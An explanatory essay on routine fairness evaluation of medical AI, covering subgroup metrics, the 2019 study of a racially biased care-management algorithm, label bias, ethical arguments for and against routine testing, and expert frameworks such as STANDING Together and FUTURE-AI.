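# Routine fairness evaluation in medical AI: the ethical case, the barriers and how far it has been adopted

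## What is a fairness evaluation of medical AI?

Medical AI is software that has learned from the data of past patients and helps with the care of new ones. A fairness evaluation checks whether such a system performs acceptably, and has acceptable effects on care, for different groups of patients. Its core is subgroup evaluation, which measures the system's performance for all patients together and for each group separately, for example by sex, age or ethnicity. A performance gap is a difference between groups on a stated measure of performance.

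The arithmetic of a fairness evaluation is mostly simple, but it is harder to decide what "works" means for a given tool and what to compare its output with. A mistake at this step caused the problem in the field's best-known case, an American algorithm that ranked patients for extra care.

### The tools

Image-reading models take a chest X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion or a slide of tissue and return a finding. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collects examples in which good average results hid failures in particular groups. Chest X-ray models missed disease more often in some demographic groups than others, and dermatology models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Lee and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how gaps arise, so the collection doesn't estimate how common such gaps are.

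Risk scores use health records or insurance claims to turn a patient's history into a number, such as the chance of developing diabetes or of missing an appointment. Some are large statistical models, and others are short lists of rules that long predate modern AI, such as APACHE II, which estimates a patient's risk of death. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a manual for hospitals, insurers and regulators, counts both as algorithms because both give a number to someone making a decision.

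Language models produce text, such as consultation summaries, replies to patients and lists of possible diagnoses. One general-purpose model can do dozens of these tasks, which makes testing harder. Researchers have found that one such model's clinical output varied with the patient's race and gender, and Lee and colleagues warn that a good result on one task or prompt wording cannot establish that a model is safe on another.

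### Three measures and a threshold

Some medical AI tools flag patients who may have a disease. A tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. If sensitivity is low in a group, the tool misses many patients there who have the disease, and if the false positive rate is high, many patients without it face needless tests and worry.

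Most tools compute a risk score for each patient and raise an alert or recommend action when the score is above a set level, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. If sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores than sick patients in another, a single threshold will give the two groups different sensitivities.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a tool gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should go on to have the outcome. Suppose 20 do, but 16 are among the 100 women and 4 are among the 100 men. The tool is then well calibrated overall but understates the risk for women and overstates it for men.

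Which fairness measure matters most depends on what the tool is for. For screening tools, *A concise framework for fairness* (Jagtiani, Karabacak and Margetis, 2025) gives priority to missed cases, because a miss delays diagnosis and treatment. For diagnostic tools, it considers misses and false alarms together. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues bases the choice on the consequences of a mistake. In an emergency department, sensitivity matters most, because a quick first assessment takes few resources and the priority is not to overlook critically ill patients. In a programme with few places, calibration matters most, because a place given to someone who does not need it is lost to someone who does. A choice between measures is necessary because groups cannot always be equal on all of them at once.

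### A gap that the average hides

Suppose 1,000 patients in a test have the disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The tool finds 92% of the cases in group A and 70% in group B.

| | Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% |
| Group B | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 898 | 102 | 89.8% |

The overall sensitivity of 89.8% is close to group A's 92% because it is an average weighted by the number of patients: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.8%. A sick patient in group B has a 30% risk of being missed, nearly four times the 8% risk in group A. Group B therefore accounts for 29% of the misses but only a tenth of the cases. If sensitivity in group B fell to 50%, the overall figure would drop by only two points, to 87.8%. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would probably consider it good and have no reason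 to investigate further.

A gap like this does not by itself prove harm. Lee and colleagues distinguish a difference in model performance from a patient safety signal, which is a difference that could plausibly contribute to preventable harm given how clinicians use the tool. Documenting harm, such as a delayed diagnosis, requires evidence about what happened to patients. Some of the 30 missed patients may come to no harm if a radiologist reads every scan, but the harm may be considerable if the tool decides whose scan is read first. The gap could also partly reflect chance, because with only 100 cases the 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

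### Where in development to look

A group can be disadvantaged at any point from the first idea for a tool to its daily use, as the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026) stresses. The table lists the usual stages. "Developer" here means the company, university or hospital team that builds the system, and the label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict.

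| Stage | What happens | What a fairness evaluation can check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and label | The developer decides what the tool is for and picks a label | Whether the label reflects what clinicians care about equally well in every group |
| Data | The developer gathers records or images of past patients | How many patients and how many cases each group contributes, and whether measurements are equally reliable |
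| Training | The model learns patterns that link the data to the label | Whether candidate models with similar overall performance have different gaps |
| Internal test | The developer tries the model on held-back patients from the same source | Sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration by group, with margins of error |
| External test | The developer or an outside team tries it on patients from other institutions | Whether the results for each group hold up with other populations and equipment |
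| Local evaluation | A hospital tests the system on its own patients' data | Whether the system works for the groups this hospital treats, at the threshold it will use |
| Monitoring | The hospital or developer follows the system in use | Whether gaps open as patients, equipment or software change, and whether delays or complaints cluster in one group |

A check at one stage does not replace a check at another. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and they perform worse in Black patients. A model can use oximeter readings as input or learn to predict them. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model may appear to perform well while reproducing the device's error, because the error was present before anyone built the model.

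The number of patients from a group in the training data does not determine how well a model will perform on that group. Petersen (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, notes that models often perform poorly on groups with few patients in the data, but have sometimes performed better on groups absent from the data than on well-represented ones. Some groups are harder to measure. For instance, abdominal ultrasound gives more distorted images in obese patients, and increasing their share of the training data would not by itself make the images clearer.

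Later stages of evaluation matter because hospitals differ. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that a model that passes its tests in well-resourced academic centres may need recalibration to work in rural or poorer populations. A small hospital may have too few patients from a group to test how well the model works for them. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest relying on evidence from several other sites, introducing the model in steps, or restricting its use while the hospital collects data. They say the hospital should not take a lack of evidence to mean that the model performs equally well across groups.

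### The care-management algorithm

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to identify candidates. By industry estimates, such algorithms score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

Outside researchers can seldom see how such products work. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used algorithm's scores, input data and label, along with a record of what later happened to the patients. They studied primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital's programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for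 enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

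When the researchers repeated the comparison with medical costs in place of illness, the gap nearly vanished. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 over the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm with total medical spending as the label, as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated on average $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to lower trust and unequal treatment when patients see doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending will rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

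To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They took the White patient just above the 97th-percentile line and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point. The figures give the share of flagged patients who were Black, not the share of Black patients who got help, and the 46.5% comes from the simulated swaps rather than a retrained algorithm.

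Actually retraining the model changed the figure less. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. The share was 21.0% with avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% with the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model predicted spending less well. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model, but for 14.8% of active chronic conditions, against 10.5%.

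Doctors' judgement had corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those among them with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which replicated the result in its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement on a measure of health was to be expected once the label included health, but the change needed no new statistical technique, and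 the algorithm still did not use race.

### Passing a test against a bad label

Label bias arises when the outcome a model learns to predict is a poor proxy for what matters, and a worse proxy for some groups than for others. If spending had reflected need equally poorly for everyone, the algorithm would have been inaccurate but would not have favoured White patients over Black ones.

A careful subgroup evaluation can miss label bias. If the manufacturer had checked its algorithm's calibration by race against the label, it would have found that Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly equal costs, and the algorithm would have passed. The calculations would have been correct, but the test uses the same label as the training data, so any fault in the label also affects the test.

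The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues therefore begins with the question of what the algorithm should ideally predict, given the decision it informs. No automated check can answer this question. The evaluator writes down the ideal target and the actual one, finds variables in the data that are closer to the ideal, and compares their averages between groups at each level of the algorithm's score. These variables also have flaws. For example, a patient who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis of a chronic illness, so the playbook recommends using several measures.

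The same mismatch occurs well beyond care management. A model that predicts the onset of a disease often learns from billing codes, and whether a code appears in the record depends partly on the doctor, the hospital and the insurer. For arthritis of the knee, the usual label is what a radiologist sees on the X-ray, and radiologists overlook some causes of pain that affect underserved patients. The playbook team worked with an academic medical centre to examine the Emergency Severity Index, the rule-based score that nearly every American emergency department uses to decide who is seen first. The score depends partly on how many resources a patient is likely to consume. The team tested it against a list of conditions that emergency physicians and nurses said they would not want to miss, and found that it caught critical illness much better in White patients than in Black patients. The playbook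 reports that label bias was far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups, though this reflects one team's experience with its partner organisations rather than a survey.

Bad labels can also make a test show a performance gap that does not exist, just as they can hide a real one. Petersen describes a model that scores badly in the test because it is right about patients whom an expert or an automatic process has mislabelled. A false gap can appear when such labelling errors are more frequent in one group.

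### One study and a routine

The 2019 paper was a one-off fairness study, in which outside researchers with rare access to data examined one product already in wide use. In routine evaluation, the developer or the hospital tests how every system performs for different patient groups, before launch and again afterwards, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. According to the playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues, this requires somebody senior to keep a list of all algorithms in use and a permanent team to document how each performs for underserved groups. The playbook also calls for audits on a schedule or after set triggers, such as new imaging equipment or a move from adult to child patients. Researchers could publish many fairness studies while hardly any hospital worked like this, so the number of such studies is weak evidence of routine practice.

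Doing an evaluation, reporting it and acting on it are separate steps. Doing it means computing the system's results for each group. Reporting it means giving those results to the people who buy, use, regulate or are subject to the system. Acting on it means changing, restricting or withdrawing the system in response to the results, or deciding for stated reasons to leave it as it is.

In the care-management case, the researchers published their evaluation in *Science*, but the paper named neither the algorithm nor its developer, so a hospital could not tell from it whether its own product was at fault. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* adds that eight of the top US health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment. The manufacturer had tested a new label, and the paper expressed hope that a future version would include improvements.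 More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) stated in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use.

Evidence about one of these activities is therefore weak evidence about the others. A developer that publishes no results by group may have computed them and kept them private. A hospital that receives a full table of results may file it and change nothing. For this reason, Lee and colleagues propose that every check have a named reviewer and a person with the authority to restrict or stop the system.

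## Why do ethicists argue that it should be routine?

Ethicists give four main reasons for testing how well every medical AI system works for different patient groups. First, an untested tool can do harm that its makers could have foreseen. Second, without comparing groups, nobody can tell whether a tool's benefits reach patients fairly. Third, medicine normally expects evidence from the kinds of patients who will receive a treatment. Fourth, patients cannot challenge a pattern of errors that nobody has measured. Critics mostly dispute what equal results across groups prove and how much delay the testing is worth, and few object to measurement itself.

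### How the demand took shape

Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, warned that clinical algorithms could pick up racial bias from past care, as sentencing tools in American courts had from their own data. They wanted medicine to deal with this early and to hold AI systems to the ethical standards that guide clinicians. They did not ask for tests by patient group, and they left open whether to use laws, programming methods or task forces. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such proposals, Char and other colleagues later described evaluation tasks for every stage of an AI system, from conception to implementation.

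At the end of the same year, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) made the demand specific in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, proposing a formal review before any model goes into use. Reviewers would compare the model's performance, and the resources it allocates, across groups. Representatives of the groups at risk would help decide whether to launch it, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

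Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, extend the argument to the choice of which problems to work on. They divide development into five steps (problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and use) and show how injustice can enter at each. For example, cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease are similarly severe, but the US National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis, which is more common in White people. Testing finished models cannot show which problems were passed over. When models are audited, they recommend looking for harm in each group rather than in the population as a whole.

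The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on AI for health in 2021, and the International Telecommunication Union issued an edition of it as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). WHO asks for rigorous, independently overseen tests in the settings where a tool will be used, broad enough to show differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. It later issued guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other data. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* summarises that guidance as recommending mandatory independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. WHO's guidance binds developers and hospitals only if a government adopts it.

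### Harm that someone could have foreseen

The first argument applies the old medical rule against doing harm, which ethicists call non-maleficence. No single author sets it out in full, but Char, Rajkomar, Chen and WHO all supply parts of it:

1. People who build or use a clinical tool must take reasonable steps to prevent harm they can foresee.
2. They can foresee that a model may work worse for some groups, because the ways this happens are well known.
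3. Testing by group is a reasonable step, since it costs little compared with the harm and often nothing else would reveal the problem in time.
4. Therefore, releasing a tool without such a test is wrong, even if the tool later proves safe for everyone.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Char and colleagues note that attempts to predict heart disease in nonwhite populations with data from the Framingham Heart Study overestimated risk in some cases and underestimated it in others. Chen and colleagues describe a model for acute kidney injury that was built with data from 703,782 adults. Only 6.38% of the patients in the training data were women, and the model performed worse for women.

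Rajkomar and colleagues show how such a gap could hurt patients, using a hypothetical system that alerts a hospital's emergency team when a patient is deteriorating. If the system is less sensitive for Black patients, staff who rely on its alerts will overlook more of those who are deteriorating. If more of its alerts for Black patients are false, staff may learn to ignore those alerts, including the correct ones. In both cases, clinicians cannot allow for the gap if they don't know it exists.

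The third premise is easier to attack. Comparing results by sex may take an afternoon, but comparing them by ethnicity may be impossible where nobody records it. Chen and colleagues note that Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases. Where the information is missing, the argument supports a duty to collect it, which costs more and raises privacy concerns.

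In its 2021 guidance, WHO says that funders, developers and users must all keep measuring whether an AI system harms particular patients or groups once it is used in patient care.

### Three kinds of equality

Avoiding harm is too modest a goal for Rajkomar and colleagues. The American Medical Association had already adopted a policy in 2018 that AI should not introduce or worsen disparities. They argue that health care organisations should go further and use AI to reduce the disparities that exist. Their case rests on distributive justice, the part of ethics concerned with who gets what:

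1. The benefits of health care should reach people fairly, whatever group they belong to.
2. A model in use distributes benefits and burdens, because it affects who gets a diagnosis, a false alarm or a place in a programme.
3. Nobody can judge whether that distribution is fair without comparing groups.
4. Therefore, the comparison belongs in the design, testing and use of every such model.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but people disagree about what "fairly" means. Rajkomar and colleagues distinguish three meanings.

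| | What the evaluator compares | Where it matters most | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | Whether patients' health benefits equally in each group or, in a stricter version, whether existing differences in health also shrink | Everywhere; the authors call it the most critical | It is hard to know before the tool is in use |
| Equal performance | Sensitivity, the false positive rate, or the share of alerts that are correct | Tools that detect a condition or a danger | The treatment that follows may work less well in one group |
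| Equal allocation | The share of each group that the tool selects, if necessary after adjusting for illness | Scarce help, or labels that reflect past undertreatment | It ignores whether the tool selected the right people |

Equal allocation can be useful when the historical record is itself unfair. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that decides which patients with chest pain need an emergency heart procedure. If doctors used to send too few Black women for it, a model that matches the record perfectly will also select too few. Lowering the decision threshold for Black women, so that the procedure team is called at equal rates, could correct this. But it could also produce unnecessary call-outs, or doctors could dismiss the alerts out of the same prejudice that shaped the record.

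Another of their examples is a real case from University of Chicago Medicine, which wanted to predict which inpatients could go home soonest so that case managers could prevent delays for them. Postcodes helped predict length of stay. Patients from poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model could have directed case managers towards richer, mostly White patients. The hospital's data scientists and its diversity and equity committee together identified the problem and wrote a checklist for later models. Comparing accuracy alone might not have exposed the problem, because the predictions could have been correct.

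Because these kinds of equality can conflict, choosing between them is an ethical decision. Rajkomar and colleagues believe that the chosen kind can be achieved to a satisfactory level in practice, but they offer no data to support this.

### The comparison with new treatments

Medicine has long had rules for unproven treatments, and Chen and colleagues suggest borrowing them for AI: randomised trials against standard care, and a process like the one for new drugs, with a protocol for adverse events and recalls. WHO likewise wants regulators to require evidence from randomised trials, and notes that trials in diverse populations can show whether a tool is biased against some groups. The underlying argument is short:

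1. An intervention should not enter ordinary care without evidence that it works in the kinds of patients who will receive it.
2. A clinical AI tool is an intervention, and its effects can differ between groups.
3. Therefore, it needs evidence from each of the main groups before it enters ordinary care.

However, medicine often fails to meet this standard itself. Chen and colleagues cite a study estimating that 94% of adults with asthma would not have qualified for the trials that shaped asthma treatment, and another that found more than 400 established medical practices that later research contradicted. A developer could fairly ask why software should face a stricter rule than existing treatments.

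One answer is that a poor record with drugs is a reason to improve drug trials. Another is that the first tests of software are much safer, because a developer can run a model on stored records without affecting anyone's care, while a drug trial exposes people to the drug. Rajkomar and colleagues also recommend an initial period in which clinicians judge how useful the predictions are without acting on them. But unlike a drug, a model keeps changing, as do the conditions of its use, so one successful trial is not enough.

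### Errors that nobody can contest

In the 2021 guidance, WHO holds that people and groups harmed by algorithmic decisions should be able to question them and obtain redress, which can include compensation, sanctions and a guarantee that the harm will not recur. This leads to an argument from accountability:

1. People whom a decision harms are entitled to question it and seek a remedy.
2. A patient sees only one decision, while unequal treatment by a model shows up only across many patients.
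3. The developer and the hospital hold the records that would show it.
4. Therefore, they owe the public results by group.

The care-management algorithm illustrates the second premise. A Black patient whom it ranked too low could not have known that equally sick White patients ranked higher. Rajkomar and colleagues add that disadvantaged groups may lack the money, education or political influence to detect a bias, protest and force a correction. They call this agency bias. In *Machine learning in medicine*, Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018) argue that medical AI must offer transparency and accountability to earn the confidence of patients and clinicians.

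Some ethicists would instead meet the demand by requiring a system to explain its decisions. *“Just” accuracy?* defends this requirement for allocating scarce medical resources, arguing that a fair procedure requires reasons as well as good results. WHO also wants explanations where possible, but says they should not replace trial evidence of how well a system performs. WHO seems right to put trial evidence first for detecting performance gaps, because an explanation of why a model gave one patient a low score can be sensible without showing how often the model misses disease in patients like her.

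### Why not wait for a suspicion?

A hospital may miss gaps between patient groups if it tests for them only after a complaint or a worrying case, though waiting would save effort. Good average performance can hide a gap, leaving the hospital no reason to test, and clinicians who come across a missed case see one error at a time.

Developers also cannot reliably judge where to look for unfairness. Chen and colleagues argue that most researchers will deal with familiar problems, such as accuracy or a change in the data, but are unlikely to grasp the full extent of hidden ones, such as label bias and existing inequities. Rajkomar and colleagues give an example that few people would guess. Patients isolated because of an infection have their vital signs taken less often, so a model that relies on those measurements may be slow to detect that they are deteriorating.

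Rajkomar and colleagues argue that a model can discriminate by a characteristic it never receives. Models can infer a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists cannot do, and the care-management algorithm favoured White patients without using race. Removing information such as sex or race may also make predictions worse for everyone.

These are examples and expert judgements, and none of the papers measured how often developers correctly guess where a gap will be. But the case for routine testing requires only that developers would miss many serious gaps if they tested only where they suspected one, and the examples make that likely.

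Routine testing still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which groups to compare. Rajkomar and colleagues warn against defaulting to traditional or easily measured categories. A standard comparison by sex, age and ethnicity would not have picked out the patients in isolation. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* proposes ethical review of every difference between groups, not just those that hurt disadvantaged groups, though it would not give each difference the same weight.

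### Equal figures do not guarantee justice

*When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, a 2020 conference abstract by McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, criticises attempts to make a model fair by adjusting it mathematically. Such methods assume that one can calculate how much of a difference in health between groups comes from bias, but biology, prejudice and poor access to care combine in ways that are hard to separate. Some differences are real and relevant to a patient's risk, so a model that suppresses them will predict less accurately. Its output may look fair even though the care that follows is unfair, and this may become apparent only after years.

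Selecting equal shares of two groups for treatment can leave sick people untreated when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 people in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, and a clinic can treat 300 people. With a perfect test, it could treat all 300 sick people. If the clinic selects equal shares of both groups, it must take 150 from each, so at least 50 sick people in the first group will go without treatment while 50 healthy people in the second receive it. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest that evaluators first adjust for differences in illness, but this requires knowledge of causes that McCradden and colleagues consider hard to obtain.

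Many of the usual fairness measures are also poorly suited to medicine. They became prominent in a dispute over risk scores in American courts, where a high score always counts against the defendant. In medicine, a high score may bring a patient extra nursing or a needless biopsy, so the same difference in scores can be an advantage or a burden. A study whose abstract the Inclusive Design Research Centre reposts concludes that fairness analyses in health care don't account for context and causes well enough to explain how disparities arise. Nigam Shah, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, says in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* that people assume correcting a model's estimates will correct who benefits, but "that might be wishful thinking".

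Models that predict deaths from pneumonia illustrate the problem with causes. Chen and colleagues recount that such models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The records did show fewer deaths among these patients, but only because the hospital treated them more aggressively. Checking the models against recorded deaths in each subgroup would probably have found nothing wrong, but using the scores to decide who needed intensive treatment could have been fatal for patients with asthma.

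A model can work equally well for all groups and still increase inequality if only wealthy academic hospitals have it, as the systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* points out.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat equal figures as proof of fairness or to make automatic corrections, but they weaken the case for measuring much less. McCradden and colleagues call the computational methods valuable for highlighting inequalities. Rajkomar and colleagues agree that outcomes matter most, and they ask for comparisons of performance and allocation partly because evaluators can make these before patients are at risk. The objections do show that a good evaluation requires questioning the label and following what happens to patients.

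Philosophers also disagree about whether it is always wrong for an algorithm to perform better for some groups than for others. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which work better for groups that medicine has traditionally served badly. Such algorithms would fail the standard fairness tests, but Grote and Keeling argue that the decision about care is what matters morally, not the algorithm's output. Their position still depends on subgroup evaluation, because without it no one would know which algorithms work better for these groups.

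### Delay, and the care patients get now

WHO concedes that caution has drawbacks. People expect machines to be perfect while accepting that humans err, and doctors may overrate their own skill. If a good tool goes unused, patients may suffer or die avoidably, and WHO says that failing to use it can then be blameworthy. A tool may also be worth its risks where health workers are scarce, even if it would not be in a rich country. A demanding fairness test could therefore delay a tool that would help the groups the test was meant to protect.

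On this view, a tool should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise get. The tool in the earlier example finds 92% of cases in group A and 70% in the smaller group B. If doctors alone find 75% in A and 60% in B, the tool widens the gap from 15 to 22 percentage points, but it also finds 10 more of every 100 cases in group B. Blocking it because of the gap would leave group B worse off. The tool would still fail even the milder version of equal outcomes, because group A gains much more than group B.

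But suppose that doctors alone find 80% of cases in group B. If the tool replaces their judgement, it will miss 10 more of every 100 cases there. The tool's overall sensitivity is the same in both scenarios, so a hospital can tell which one it is in only by comparing the tool's results with those of existing care in each group. The objection is therefore a good reason not to demand equality before launch, but it is also a reason to test by group.

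How much delay a test causes depends on what it requires. Breaking down existing results by patient group takes little time. Recruiting enough patients from a small group may take years, and WHO acknowledges that full clinical trials are slow, expensive and awkward for software that keeps changing. One alternative is lighter scrutiny before launch and close monitoring afterwards. WHO doubts that this would be easy, and fears it would come too late for people who have no clinician to protect them from a tool's bad advice. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest a gradual launch with continuous measurement, which at least limits how many patients an undiscovered gap in performance can affect.

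WHO does not accept urgency as a general excuse for adopting AI tools without adequate evidence. Health systems did this during the Covid-19 pandemic, and WHO argues that the emergency should have made companies and governments more vigilant. It also acknowledges that openness about training data and assumptions may only delay the use of a poorly suited tool in low-income countries, which prevents harm but brings no benefit. Tools that work there require different incentives and different developers.

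### Who bears the duty?

Chen and colleagues place responsibility on a broad community, beginning with technical researchers. Developers are an obvious starting point because they hold the training data and can change the model, but relying on them alone is risky. Doctors have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first and can lose the right to practise. WHO observes that AI developers owe patients no such duty, answer to their companies and face no comparable sanctions. Char and colleagues had raised the same concern in 2018, noting that the people who build and buy these systems seldom give care at the bedside.

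Hospitals cannot pass the duty back to the supplier either, because they choose whether to use a tool, often set its decision threshold, and know which patients they treat. WHO holds that institutions must take responsibility for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms work. Regulators can compel companies to produce evidence that no single hospital could obtain. WHO wants them to require or conduct monitoring for bias once a product is on the market.

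With so many parties involved, each may assume that another has tested for fairness. WHO proposes holding everyone who helped develop or deploy a system collectively responsible for any harm it causes, whatever their intentions or power to prevent it. This gives all of them a motive to be careful, but it does not specify which test each should run. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* proposes a more practical division of the work, in which developers produce evidence from representative patients, regulators scrutinise performance by group, health care organisations consider equity when they buy systems, and health systems monitor the effects in use.

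That division assumes a capable regulator, which many low- and middle-income countries lack. WHO warns that approval in a rich country may be a poor guide to how a tool will work for patients in these countries. More of the duty there falls on developers and on hospitals that have few resources for testing.

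## What do the proposed frameworks ask developers to do?

Since 2020, several expert groups have turned the ethical case for fairness evaluation into practical instructions. Their frameworks largely agree that a developer should describe the data, name the groups at risk before testing, measure performance in each group, search for unexpected gaps, and plan a response. But almost none of them limits how large a gap may be, so a developer could follow every step, find a serious gap, and still have no rule for whether to release the tool.

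### Where the frameworks come from

Two of the frameworks were developed through large international votes. STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023) contains 29 items, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) explains the items and how the project chose them. The project used a Delphi process, in which experts vote on a draft in several rounds and the organisers revise it between rounds. Voters came from 25 countries. The first online round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and a third, on one late addition, had 71. In June 2023, 26 people settled the list at a two-day meeting.

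Items could easily stay in during the online rounds, because the organisers dropped one only if at least 75% of voters wanted it removed. The final meeting was stricter, and an item needed 70% of votes in favour. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) covers trustworthy medical AI in general, and three of its 30 recommendations concern fairness. It reports that 117 experts from 50 countries had taken part by the end of the process. In the final vote, less than 5% disagreed with any recommendation.

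Smaller teams wrote the others. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, took a method for auditing AI inside companies and adapted it for hospitals. JustEFAB, short for Justice, Equity, Fairness and Anti-Bias, is a 2023 guideline from a team led by the bioethicist Melissa McCradden. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, wrote procedures for hospitals, drawing on a workshop with 77 people from ten American health care organisations and four partner organisations.

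The agreement between these frameworks is only partly independent, because the same people worked on several of them. All six people who wrote the audit also helped write STANDING Together, and one of them also worked on FUTURE-AI. Consensus also shows only what experts consider sensible, not that tools built this way have smaller performance gaps.

### Describe the data

STANDING Together starts with the dataset, because developers cannot plan a test without knowing whom the data covers. The documentation should state where the data came from, how the curators sampled it, and which groups it includes or leaves out. It should also give the share of patients whose characteristics are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and describe whether some groups have more missing data or less reliable measurements.

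Under one item, the curators should explain who chose each label and how, and highlight any label at high risk of bias, such as a proxy for the thing that matters. If the developers of the care-management algorithm had followed this item, they would have had to state that they used medical spending as a proxy for medical need.

Developers who use a dataset should make this documentation available, or explain why they cannot, such as for commercial reasons. They should also report any mismatch between the dataset's original purpose and the tool's. Data from a clinical trial, for example, covers only patients who met the trial's entry rules.

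Lekadir and colleagues ask for similar work. They grade each recommendation as "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate grades for research prototypes and tools meant for patients.

| FUTURE-AI recommendation | Research prototype | Tool for clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Define possible sources of bias at the design stage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Collect patients' characteristics, such as sex, age and ethnicity, and details of how the data was acquired | Recommended | Recommended |
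| Evaluate bias and, when needed, test ways to correct it | Recommended | Highly recommended |

These grades are inconsistent for clinical tools, because collecting patients' characteristics has a lower grade than the test that depends on them. The third recommendation applies only "when possible", meaning when the characteristics are available, so a developer who never collects them can avoid the framework's strongest fairness demand.

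The two large frameworks also treat incomplete records differently. If complete data is difficult to collect, Lekadir and colleagues allow developers to estimate the missing characteristics or remove the patients concerned, depending on the case. Alderman and colleagues note that data from underserved populations is more likely to be incomplete, so removing patients could exclude these populations disproportionately. Their recommendations ask developers to check whether the data's limitations differ for patients with unknown characteristics.

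### Name the groups before testing

STANDING Together asks developers to identify "contextualised groups of interest" in advance. People in each group share a characteristic with a known or suspected link to worse health outcomes in the tool's area of use. Developers can identify these groups through published research, clinicians, people with relevant experience and early analysis of the data. They should include the groups in the tool's data where possible and state which ones are missing.

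The project was originally funded to work on racial and ethnic inequality. Its organisers chose not to require a list of characteristics because the relevant ones vary between countries and uses. Their examples include pregnancy, disability, language, occupation and caste, and they suggest testing combinations, such as young women, where relevant. This flexibility suits a worldwide guideline, but it lets developers choose convenient groups. Naming the groups before the test at least prevents developers from picking them after seeing the results.

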